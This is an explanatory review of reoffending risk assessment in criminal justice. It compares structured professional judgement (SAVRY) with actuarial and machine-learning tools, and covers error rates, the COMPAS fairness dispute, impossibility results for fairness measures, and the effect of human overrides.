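# Algorithmic risk assessment and structured professional judgement in criminal justice: accuracy, group fairness and the effect of human discretion

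## How the risk of reoffending is assessed

Risk assessment in criminal justice means estimating how likely a person is to offend again. Judges use the estimate when they set bail or pass sentence, probation services use it to decide how closely to supervise someone, and parole boards use it to decide whom to release. Nearly every US state and the federal system have adopted some form of risk assessment, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from around 2019. The estimate can come from a professional, a formula or a combination of the two. Researchers have argued for decades about which of these is most accurate, and more recently about which is fairest to groups such as Black defendants.

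### Four kinds of assessment

The oldest way to assess the risk of reoffending is unaided judgement, in which a psychologist, social worker or prison officer talks to the person, reads the file and makes a forecast from training and experience. Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui (2026) write in *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning* that this was the dominant method until the middle of the twentieth century, and that its main weakness was reliability, because two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same young person. Judges still use it when they decide bail or sentence without a risk score.

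Actuarial instruments, introduced in the 1970s, use a fixed formula to turn rated or recorded factors into a score, and the score into a risk category. An early example, the Salient Factor Score, guided US parole decisions with points for prior convictions, age at first arrest, history of escape and drug dependency. Most of these factors are static, meaning that nothing the person does now can change them, so the score could forecast risk but did not identify anything a caseworker could help the person change. From the 1980s developers added dynamic factors, which can change, such as schooling, drug use or parental supervision. Instruments of this later type include the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which courts and probation services use in many countries, and the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI), which follows a young person's case from first assessment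 to closure. The debate about fairness most often concerns two US tools, COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). COMPAS, a commercial product, began as software for managing corrections caseloads, and courts now use it at sentencing. The PSA, which the Arnold Foundation created, informs decisions about release before trial.

Structured professional judgement uses a fixed list of factors but no formula for combining them. A trained assessor gathers information, rates each factor, weighs the ratings as the case seems to require and plans how to reduce the risk. According to Jung and Thomas (2022), in *A Compendium of Risk and Needs Tools for Assessing Male Youths*, the assessor can pick treatment targets and anticipate situations in which a youth might offend, but the final category has no probability attached to it, and the freedom to weigh factors allows subjectivity and bias. Clinicians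 use the method mostly to plan treatment and supervision, both for violent adults, with tools such as the HCR-20, and for adolescents, with the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY).

A machine-learning model also produces a score, but a computer chooses its weights by fitting them to many past cases with known outcomes to minimise its errors. The resulting model may be far too complex to write out as a list of points. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on bail, sentencing and parole, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify no other machine-learning model in real use.

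Most courts therefore use simpler tools than the word "algorithm" suggests, and nearly all of these tools are weighted scores. The PSA has nine factors, whose weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and are rounded to whole numbers for easy adding. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, publishes little about how the tool works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a plain weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest why courts have stayed with such tools. Data on age, record, pending charges and employment contain few of the complicated patterns that machine learning is good at finding, and simulations give conflicting results on whether it predicts crime any better. Machine learning is also harder to explain to a defendant. So almost all the evidence about algorithms in real courtrooms concerns weighted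 scores, while the case for machine learning rests mainly on simulations using past decisions.

### One youth, assessed twice

SAVRY covers ages 12 to 18 and has 24 risk factors in three groups, plus six protective factors. Suppose a youth court wants an assessment of Daniel, an invented 15-year-old who has admitted punching another boy and taking his phone. He has two earlier findings of guilt for shoplifting, the first at 14, and he missed several appointments under the supervision order that followed.

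The assessor first collects information. In *Violence risk and personality assessment in adolescents*, Skřivánková, Páv and colleagues (2023) rated 401 Czech adolescents on SAVRY using separate interviews with the young person and with an adult who knew the case, and medical and court files where these existed. Daniel's assessor works the same way, and learns from his school that at 14 he broke a classmate's nose in a fight. Nobody called the police, and the incident is not in the court record.

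Next comes a rating of low, moderate or high for every risk factor. For history of violence the manual's rule is a count: no violent act means low, one or two acts mean moderate, and three or more mean high. Daniel has two known acts, so the rating is moderate. (Skřivánková and colleagues divided the violent adolescents in their sample at the same point, between two acts and three.) Other items leave more room. Two careful assessors could easily differ on how reckless a 15-year-old has to be before his impulsivity counts as high. A complete set of ratings for Daniel might look like this:

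| Group | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical (10 factors) | Early initiation of violence; self-harm or suicide attempts; childhood maltreatment; parental criminality; early caregiver disruption | History of violence; non-violent offending; past supervision failures; exposure to violence in the home; poor school achievement | None |
| Social and contextual (6) | Peer rejection; lack of personal or social support | Stress and poor coping; poor parental management; community disorganisation | Peer delinquency |
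| Individual (8) | Low empathy or remorse; attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | Negative attitudes; substance use difficulties; anger management problems; poor compliance; low commitment to school or work | Risk-taking or impulsivity |

The assessor then marks which of six protective factors are present: prosocial involvement, strong social support, strong attachments, a positive attitude towards intervention and authority, a strong commitment to school, and a resilient personality. Daniel plays for a football team, which counts as prosocial involvement. He also trusts an uncle who gives him weekend work, which counts as both support and an attachment. The other three factors are absent. The form has space for anything else the assessor thinks relevant.

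The assessor must now rate Daniel's risk of violence as low, moderate or high. The assessor decides this summary rating by judgement, because the manual has no weights or cut-off. A researcher could count each low as 0, each moderate as 1 and each high as 2, and reach a SAVRY total of 17 out of 48, but the tool's own procedure does not use this total. Two assessors could both follow the manual and reach different ratings. One might choose moderate, because Daniel has only ever been violent in the company of the same two friends and his uncle is willing to keep him occupied in the afternoons. The other might choose high, because the second attack was planned and the first was not.

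A short points formula, also invented for this example, treats Daniel quite differently. It gives 1 point for one or two earlier findings of guilt and 2 for more. It gives 1 point if the first finding came at age 14 or 15 and 2 if it came earlier. A violent current offence adds 1, and so does breach of an earlier order. A total of 0 or 1 is low risk, 2 or 3 is moderate, and 4 to 6 is high. Daniel scores 1 on each of the four items, so his total of 4 makes him high risk. Any two clerks with the same file will get the same answer. The formula ignores the uncle, the football, the fight at school and anyone's opinion of his friends. If Daniel had kept his appointments, he would have scored 3 and been rated moderate.

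Real scales of this type are longer. New Jersey's Juvenile Risk Assessment Scale, for boys convicted of sexual offences, has 14 items worth 0 to 2 points each, with thresholds of 10 points for medium risk and 20 for high. Some items, such as the boy's response to treatment, still require judgement. Daniel's two results don't show which method is right about him. Finding out which is more accurate requires following a large number of cases for years.

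### Where people enter

People can influence an assessment when they rate the items, when they judge the overall risk, and when they decide the case.

Human and formula-based assessment overlap at the level of items, because people often supply the answers or ratings that a formula combines. According to The Appeal, most US tools combine court records with a questionnaire filled in by an official, such as a pretrial officer or a prison social worker. The PSA is an exception and uses only records. A machine-learning model that takes SAVRY items as inputs relies on human ratings, so any bias in those ratings passes into the model.

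The methods differ most clearly in how they reach an overall judgement of risk. With SAVRY, the assessor makes that judgement, whereas an actuarial instrument calculates the risk level with a formula. If a professional then changes that level, this is one form of override.

People still decide cases throughout this field, and risk is only part of what they consider. A judge may accept that a man is unlikely to reoffend and still imprison him because the offence was serious. A judge's departure from a tool's recommendation also counts as an override, but it may reflect a view about punishment rather than a different forecast.

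Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a notation for what human judgement might add to a formula. Let *X* stand for recorded facts such as age and prior convictions, *U* for relevant facts that the data do not capture, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* for noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner in court. A formula's forecast is then *f*(*X*), and a judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). Discretion improves the forecast if the judge gains more from *U* than they lose to *ε*. Discretion can also narrow or widen differences between groups. A probation officer who knows that police stop everyone on a certain estate may discount a record that a formula would count in full, and so narrow the gap. An officer who treats sullenness as a sign of danger, and sees it more often in boys of one ethnic group, will widen it. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger could well differ between rating a single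 item and deciding to detain someone.

### Measuring errors

Take 100 young people whom a tool has labelled high or low risk, and whom researchers then follow for two years:

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Labelled low risk | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of the group that goes on to reoffend, is 30%. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who were labelled high risk, is 20 out of 70, or 29%. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who were labelled low risk, is 10 out of 30, or 33%. The label was right in 70 of the 100 cases, but a tool that called everybody low risk would also have been right in 70, so accuracy alone is a poor guide.

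The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of people labelled high-risk who did not reoffend. Of the 40 people given that label, 20 did not reoffend, which is 50%. The false positive rate divides the same 20 by all 70 people who did not reoffend, which gives about 29%. Critics and defenders of a tool often cite figures with different denominators, and when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all such figures at once.

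All these rates depend on the threshold for "high risk". A lower threshold identifies more future reoffenders but also wrongly labels more people who would not reoffend. How to balance these errors is a moral choice, since a false positive may lead to a person losing their liberty or job, and a false negative may lead to someone else being injured.

Researchers therefore prefer to compare tools by the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counted as half. The table contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The reoffender has the higher label in 20 × 50 = 1,000 of them, and the two labels are the same in 900, which adds 450. The AUC is therefore 1,450 ÷ 2,100, or 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jung and Thomas report a convention in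 which a moderate effect begins at 0.64 and a large one at 0.71. A systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the invented tool ranks people about as well as the real ones.

An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool that ranks them well can still mislead a judge about how dangerous the top group is. The Appeal gives the example of the US federal pretrial tool, which sorts defendants into five levels. Fewer than 20% of the people in level 5, the highest, face a new charge while on release, though a judge might assume that nearly all of them would.

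The table also gives outcomes for all 100 people, which researchers often do not have, because they can observe reoffending in the community only among people who are there. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. If a court had detained 15 of the 40 high-risk youths, researchers would have outcomes for only the other 25. If the judge detained the youths with the most worrying signs, those left at liberty would be safer than the group as a whole, and the tool's high-risk label would look less accurate than it is. The problem is worst in comparisons between judges and models. When a model would have freed a defendant whom the judge jailed, no record exists of what that defendant would have done, and the researcher has to estimate it. Supervision distorts the results in a similar way. If a high rating brings Daniel good help and he stops offending, he is recorded as a false positive.

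### What counts as reoffending

Studies measure recidivism as rearrest, reconviction or return to prison, none of which is the same as committing a crime. Many offences lead to no arrest, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. COMPAS's developers, for example, defined recidivism as rearrest within two years. The Appeal objects that the chance of rearrest depends at least as much on policing as on the person's conduct. Police in the United States often concentrate on poor neighbourhoods where many residents are Black or Latino. Arrests are also used both as a predictor and as the outcome. Bradley Bridge, a defence lawyer in Philadelphia, called this "a compounding problem", because one arrest makes the next more likely whether or not the person's behaviour has changed.

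Undetected reoffending can greatly change the measured error rates. Suppose that five of the 20 false positives in the table did offend again but were never caught. The true false positive rate is then 15 out of 65, or 23%, rather than 29%. If police catch nearly everyone who reoffends in one group but miss many in another, a tool with the same error rates for both groups will appear to have different ones, or a real difference may not show up. Reconviction is a stricter test than rearrest, but it also depends on the decisions of prosecutors and courts. A return to prison may follow a missed appointment rather than a new crime. Some researchers ask young people what offences they have committed, which avoids relying on police records but depends on honest answers. Human assessors face the same problem, because they read the same arrest records and researchers score their predictions against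 the same outcomes.

### The legal background

Whether human judgement improves on a formula matters legally because courts and legislators have made a human role a condition of using one. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence that followed a COMPAS report, finding that the score was one piece of information among many and had not determined the punishment. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. *Recital 42*, on the European Commission's website, ties this ban to the presumption of innocence. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime, which are classed as high-risk instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission also classes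 reoffending scores for detained youths, probation, prisons and criminal courts as high-risk. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the duties on high-risk systems of this kind do not start until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). An amending regulation postponed them and came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A SAVRY form that an assessor completes by hand is not an AI system, whereas a machine-learning model trained on SAVRY ratings would be. No Canadian government has yet enacted laws on the use of AI by police or criminal courts, according to the executive summary of the Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (October 2026), which So (2026) quotes in *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*.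 The report makes 29 recommendations, including provincial legislation, compulsory impact assessments and public disclosure of the systems in use.

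## Why a tool cannot be fair on every measure

The current debate about fairness in risk scores began in 2016, when journalists and the company behind COMPAS drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the US news organisation ProPublica, collected the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10. The reporters counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk, which combines the company's medium and high bands. The counts come from a companion article on methods, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

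| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

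ProPublica stressed the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, pointed to the fourth row. Defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, a property called predictive parity. The company called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

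ProPublica replied that this was true but reflected only the view of the judge, who wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly called dangerous. ProPublica also mixed up two denominators. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% were rated higher risk, but the reply presents this figure as a share of Black "higher risk defendants". Among Black defendants rated higher risk, 37% did not reoffend, compared with 41% among white defendants rated higher risk.

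Later researchers found faults in ProPublica's analysis, but none that removes the gap. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that a mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake also distorted the share of high-risk labels that proved right, but it barely affected the false positive and false negative rates. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, questioned ProPublica's further claim that Black defendants got higher scores even after a statistical adjustment for age, sex and criminal record. They argue that COMPAS scores seem to depend nonlinearly on age and that the adjustment missed this, although ProPublica's model did use three age bands, which can capture a nonlinear relationship crudely. More tellingly, they found that a model using only a defendant's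 age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so the gap can arise without a secret formula.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the dispute with a single equation, which follows from counting people.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. It contains *pN* people who will reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high risk, and those labels are correct. Now let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of high-risk labels that prove right. Each correct label then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; at a PPV of 60%, for instance, there are 40 wrong labels for every 60 right ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong high-risk labels, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

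FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any set of high and low labels, whether a person or a tool assigned them. If two groups have different base rates, the first term differs between them, so at least one of the other three quantities must differ too. The exceptions are trivial, such as a tool that makes no false positives.

The Broward figures fit the equation exactly, and it also splits ProPublica's ratio of Black to white false positive rates into parts. The first term, which depends only on the base rate, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, and would alone make the ratio 1.63. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants multiplies that by 0.85. The last term multiplies it by 1.38, because COMPAS identified 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, which brings the ratio to 1.91. The difference in base rates therefore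 accounts for much of the gap directly. It probably also accounts for some of the rest, since a group with more high scorers will usually have a larger share of its reoffenders above any given cut-off. Moving the cut-off does not help much. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted when she raised it to 7, and also among people with few or no earlier offences.

The same arithmetic applies to two groups in a study of young offenders in Catalonia, which found base rates of 46% and 32%. If a tool has the same PPV and the same false negative rate in both groups, the last two terms cancel, and the ratio of the false positive rates is 0.46/0.54 to 0.32/0.68, or about 1.81 to 1. For example, with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%, the false positive rates are 34% and 19%.

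Suppose instead that the developer insists on error-rate balance, meaning equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and that the tool labels 60% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders high risk in each group. Out of 1,000 people in the first group, 276 of the 460 reoffenders and 162 of the 540 others get the label, so it is right for 276 out of 438 people, or 63%. In the second group it is right for 192 out of 396, or 48%. A judge who knows this has a reason to take a high-risk label less seriously when the defendant comes from the second group, which is the kind of unequal treatment the developer was trying to prevent.

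Chouldechova lists three options. A developer can keep PPV equal and match the false positive rates by letting the tool miss more reoffenders in one group. A developer can also keep PPV equal and match the false negative rates, leaving the false positive rates unequal. Or the PPV can differ, which allows both error rates to match. Under the first option, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders in Broward, instead of 28%, to bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one. Chouldechova thinks the third may be best in some cases, and notes that a separate cut-off for each group would achieve it. That means giving different labels to people with the same score because of their race, which is legally problematic in the United States. *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risks Assessments* (2017) concludes that statisticians can document such trade-offs but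 that stakeholders have to settle them through legal and legislative procedures.

Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence and nothing else does. Chouldechova shows that, among non-reoffenders, the difference in average sentence between the groups is then 12 months times the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward figures, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.6 months more than white ones. Among reoffenders, Black defendants serve an average of 2.4 months more. This disadvantage arises only when the label brings a penalty. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and there a false positive means that someone receives a service they did not need.

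### Scores, and human judgement, face the same limit

Since the trouble seems to come from cutting a score into high and low, one might hope to avoid it by giving judges the probabilities themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work either. They start from three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 40%, about 40% reoffend.
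- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A method can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

Suppose reoffenders average a score of *y* and non-reoffenders a score of *x*, the same in both groups. A group with base rate *p* then has an overall average score of *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. Calibration makes this average equal to *p*, so *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). If base rates differ, no single *x* can fit both groups unless *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if the base rates are 46% and 32% and reoffenders average 0.55 in each group, calibration requires non-reoffenders to average 0.38 in the first group and 0.21 in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues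 also show that a method can almost meet the three conditions only if its predictions are almost perfect or the base rates are almost equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that this argument also applies to human decision-makers. In structured professional judgement, a SAVRY assessor attaches no probability to a summary rating of high, so calibration in the strict sense has no meaning there. But Chouldechova's equation still applies, because it needs only labels and outcomes, and summary ratings can serve as the labels. Replacing a formula with trained assessors can therefore change which measure is unequal, and by how much, but it cannot make all of them equal while base rates differ.

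In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson makes the related argument that the inequality comes from the past, which all prediction reflects like a mirror. A formula reflects digital records precisely, while a judge's intuition reflects anecdotes less clearly. If police arrested one group more often in the past, both will forecast more arrests for it. She therefore sees "every reason to expect" as much racial inequality in subjective forecasts as in algorithmic ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but the size of the inequality in subjective forecasts is still a guess.

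### Balanced errors can come from a useless tool

A tool with no predictive power can easily achieve error-rate balance. If a coin toss decides who is labelled high risk, half the reoffenders and half the non-reoffenders in every group get that label, so the false positive and false negative rates are both 50% for every group. Labelling everybody low risk also gives perfect balance, with no false positives and every reoffender missed.

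Replacing some of a tool's labels with random ones narrows the gap in error rates without closing it. The tool described earlier has false positive rates of 34% and 19% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. If coin tosses replace a randomly chosen half of its labels, the false positive rates become 42% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from about 15 points to about 8. By ProPublica's measure, the tool becomes much fairer. But its AUC falls from 0.63 to 0.56 in the first group and from 0.71 to 0.60 in the second, and more innocent people in both groups are labelled high-risk. A study that reports a narrower gap in errors also needs to report accuracy so that readers can tell an improvement from added noise.

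### What overrides do to a gap

Careless human review would have the same effect as replacing labels at random. The same arithmetic applies whether reviewers change a tool's rating when they judge a person's overall risk or judges depart from a recommendation when they decide the case.

Let *h* be the share of a group that the tool labels high risk. Reviewers raise a share *u* of the low ratings and lower a share *d* of the high ones. The share labelled high afterwards is

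*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)*u* = *u* + *h*(1 − *u* − *d*)

If *u* and *d* are the same in both groups, the *u* at the front cancels when one group's share is subtracted from the other's, and the gap shrinks to (1 − *u* − *d*) times its original size. This is true whether or not the reviewers chose well. The disparity ratio in the last column of the table is one group's rate divided by the other's.

| What the reviewers do | First group labelled high | Second group labelled high | Gap | Disparity ratio |
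|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| Raise 10% of low ratings and lower 10% of high ones, in both groups | 42% | 34% | 8 points | 1.24 |
| The same, but raise only 5% of low ratings in the second group | 42% | 30.5% | 11.5 points | 1.38 |
| Only lower 10% of high ratings, in both groups | 36% | 27% | 9 points | 1.33 |
| Only raise 10% of low ratings, in both groups | 46% | 37% | 9 points | 1.24 |

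The gap in the second row would fall by a fifth even if reviewers chose people at random, and the ratings would become less accurate. A tool that labelled 60% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders high risk would end up labelling 58% and 34%. If reviewers raised ratings slightly more often in one group than in the other, 10% against 5%, the result could reverse. In the fourth row, lowering ratings at an equal rate narrows the gap in percentage points but leaves the ratio unchanged, so two researchers could describe the same overrides as helpful or neutral depending on which measure they used.

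A wider gap does not prove prejudice either. In the earlier example with balanced errors, 33% of the people labelled low risk in the first group reoffended, compared with 21% in the second. Reviewers who were good at spotting future reoffenders would therefore raise more ratings in the first group, and the gap would grow. To find out whether overrides reflect good judgement, researchers have to compare the later behaviour of people whose ratings were changed with that of people whose ratings were not. Some agencies' override records allow this comparison.

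### The broken leg

The classic argument for letting people override a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) started the systematic comparison of the two methods. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula's data did not include broken legs, which are too rare to have influenced its weights, but any sensible person would reject the forecast because of this one.

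In criminal justice the equivalent might be a man with a long record of burglary who has since had a stroke and cannot walk. Facts like this are rare, easy to verify and decisive. Most things that tempt a professional to override the tool are not like this. Daniel's assessor may expect Daniel's uncle to keep him busy. The uncle may well matter, but many boys have helpful uncles and some of them reoffend anyway. An assessor who has met this uncle and liked him is also poorly placed to judge how much difference he makes.

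Meehl himself gave the standard reply to the broken-leg case in 1989, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. They argued that people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and spoil more forecasts than they correct. Chouldechova cites Meehl's book and a later meta-analysis for the finding that data-driven instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement.

Raising low ratings improves accuracy only if the officer is much better than chance at spotting reoffenders. In the first section's example of 100 young people, 10 of the 60 labelled low risk went on to reoffend. An officer who raises six of those ratings at random will, on average, identify one reoffender and wrongly label five others. An officer twice as good as chance will identify two and wrongly label four, which still makes the ratings less accurate overall. The officer breaks even only when three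 of the six reoffend, which is three times the average rate among people labelled low risk. High ratings are easier to correct. Since 20 of the 40 people labelled high risk did not reoffend, even lowering ratings at random does not, on average, reduce the number of correct ones.

This treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, and many people would not. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2.6, raising a rating is worthwhile if the person's chance of reoffending is above 28%, so the officer who is right two times in six now does more good than harm by raising ratings. By the same weights, that officer should almost never lower a high rating. Whether discretion helps therefore depends partly on how the two errors are weighted, which nobody may have stated. Two officers with the same insight but different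 weights will override the tool in opposite directions.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A fairness rule cannot make the best possible forecast more accurate at predicting the outcome a tool is built to predict, and will usually make it a little less accurate. Suppose a court wants to label people whose chance of rearrest is above 50%. Equalising false positive rates might require a cut-off of 60% in one group and 45% in the other. The tool would then label someone with a 47% chance but not someone with a 55% chance. Labelling the higher-risk person instead would identify more people who are later rearrested, with the same number of labels. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that meeting common definitions of fairness therefore reduces public safety to some extent, in theory.

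Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that this cost is partly an illusion. COMPAS and similar tools forecast rearrest, but courts care about crime, above all violent crime. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a model that predicts rearrest accurately will overstate Black defendants' risk of committing crime relative to white defendants'. A fairness rule that lowers the forecasts for Black defendants could then bring those forecasts closer to the truth. The researchers trained ordinary models and then adjusted ones on the Broward data. One adjustment aimed at demographic parity, meaning the same share of each group labelled low risk, and another aimed at equalised odds, another name for error-rate balance. They compared the labels with actual rearrests for 1,244 people, 441 of whom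 had been rearrested.

Their tables count a low-risk label as the "positive" result, although the main text at one point defines the word the other way round. Put in the usual terms, and with a row added for a tool that labels everyone low risk, the counts are:

| Model | Black defendants labelled high (of 621) | Other defendants labelled high (of 623) | Rearrested but labelled low | Not rearrested but labelled high | Correct labels |
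|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, first run | 218 | 82 | 231 | 90 | 74.2% |
| Adjusted for demographic parity | 14 | 9 | 421 | 3 | 65.9% |
| Ordinary model, second run | 296 | 135 | 151 | 141 | 76.5% |
| Adjusted for equalised odds | 156 | 63 | 261 | 39 | 75.9% |
| Everyone labelled low | 0 | 0 | 441 | 0 | 64.5% |

The parity model reached parity by labelling almost nobody high risk. It missed 421 of the 441 people who were rearrested, and classified 17 more people correctly than the tool that labels everyone low risk. It is close to the useless predictor, so it is little evidence of whether a useful tool could be made fairer without losing accuracy.

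The equalised-odds model is better evidence that developers can often find a less unequal model that is about as accurate, since it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy overall. It made 102 fewer false alarms but missed 110 more people who were rearrested. That is a small net loss if the two errors are equally bad, but a substantial one at the 2.6 to 1 weighting, which counts a miss as worse than a false alarm. The model's false positive rate was also still higher for Black defendants, at 7.5% compared with 2.7% for others. This gap was smaller than before in percentage points, but the ratio was slightly larger.

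The reason is probably that the models learned from the wrong target. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained them to reproduce COMPAS's own scores, because the larger dataset has no record of who reoffended. This choice also weakens their claim that ordinary models amplify bias in the data. A model trained on the scores labelled the groups even more unequally than COMPAS had, but that is the effect of training one model on another's scores. It does not measure how much COMPAS adds to any bias in arrests.

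The theoretical argument still holds despite these problems, but it depends on the kind of bias in the arrest data. If police wrongly arrest many Black people, some of the "missed reoffenders" in the table were innocent, and a low-risk label was right for them. The parity model would match the ordinary one on true reoffending only if more than a quarter of the extra 190 rearrested people it labelled low risk were innocent of any new offence. If police instead catch Black reoffenders and overlook white ones, the people arrested did reoffend, so labelling them low risk is still a mistake. The accurate correction is then to raise the forecasts for white defendants, which a fairness rule that mostly lowers everybody's label does not do.

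Low clearance rates leave room for distortion of the second kind. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If the two groups with base rates of 46% and 32% really reoffended equally often, police would have to catch reoffenders in the first group about 1.4 times as often as in the second. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite evidence of larger differences for drug offences. They accept that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little, but argue that it does not reduce safety as long as it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests. Nobody knows the size of that bias for most crimes, so Mayson concludes that adjusting an algorithm to fit an assumed offending rate replaces one unverified estimate with another. She argues that where no data fairly represent serious crime, courts have no basis for predicting it, and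 should not predict "any arrest" instead just because it is easier to measure.

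## Validation studies of SAVRY

Researchers have tested SAVRY in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia by rating groups of people, following them for years and comparing the ratings with the offences that police and courts record. The SAVRY total depends on how assessors rate the items, and the summary rating also depends on how they judge the overall risk. These studies therefore test assessors' judgement as well as the tool, but they do not examine what a court then decides.

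### A study in detail

Chu, Goh and Chong (2015), in *The Predictive Validity of Savry Ratings for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore*, studied 163 boys aged 12 to 18 who had come to a government psychology service in 2004 and 2005. The raters used old psychological reports, charge sheets and school reports without knowing who had reoffended, and the researchers collected conviction records only after the ratings were complete. Because the ratings were made years later, they could not have changed how anyone treated the boys and so prevented the offences they predicted, as can happen when boys are rated first and then followed. All the boys were on probation, so the problem of selective labels is also smaller than in studies of bail. The drawback is that the raters never met the boys.

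After an average of four and a half years, 88 boys (54%) had reoffended in some way and 26 (16%) had committed a new violent offence. The published percentages give these counts for violence:

| Summary rating | Boys | Reoffended violently | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 4 | 9% |
| Moderate | 73 | 10 | 14% |
| High | 45 | 12 | 27% |

Boys rated high risk were three times as likely to reoffend violently as boys rated low risk, but 33 of the 45 boys rated high did not reoffend violently. If only a high rating counts as a prediction of violent reoffending, the false positive rate is 24% (33 of 137), and 14 of the 26 violent reoffenders were not rated high. The AUC was 0.63 for the summary rating and 0.65 for the SAVRY total.

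Chu and colleagues also scored the boys on the YLS/CMI, which adds up 42 items by formula. The YLS/CMI total reached 0.69 for violence and the SAVRY total 0.65, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the researchers had expected SAVRY to do better because it was built for violence. Both totals reached 0.72 for reoffending of any kind. The study had only 26 violent reoffenders, too few to settle which tool predicts violence better. The 95% confidence interval for the SAVRY total runs from 0.53, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.77, very good by the standards of the field.

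### How accurate the ratings are

Pooled results are steadier. Guy (2008), in *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, combined 16 samples and found that the SAVRY total predicted any antisocial behaviour with an AUC of 0.72. For physical violence, the AUC was 0.75 across eight samples. A meta-analysis by Olver and colleagues, which Chu and colleagues cite, found that SAVRY and the YLS/CMI predicted general reoffending equally well and that SAVRY predicted violence slightly better.

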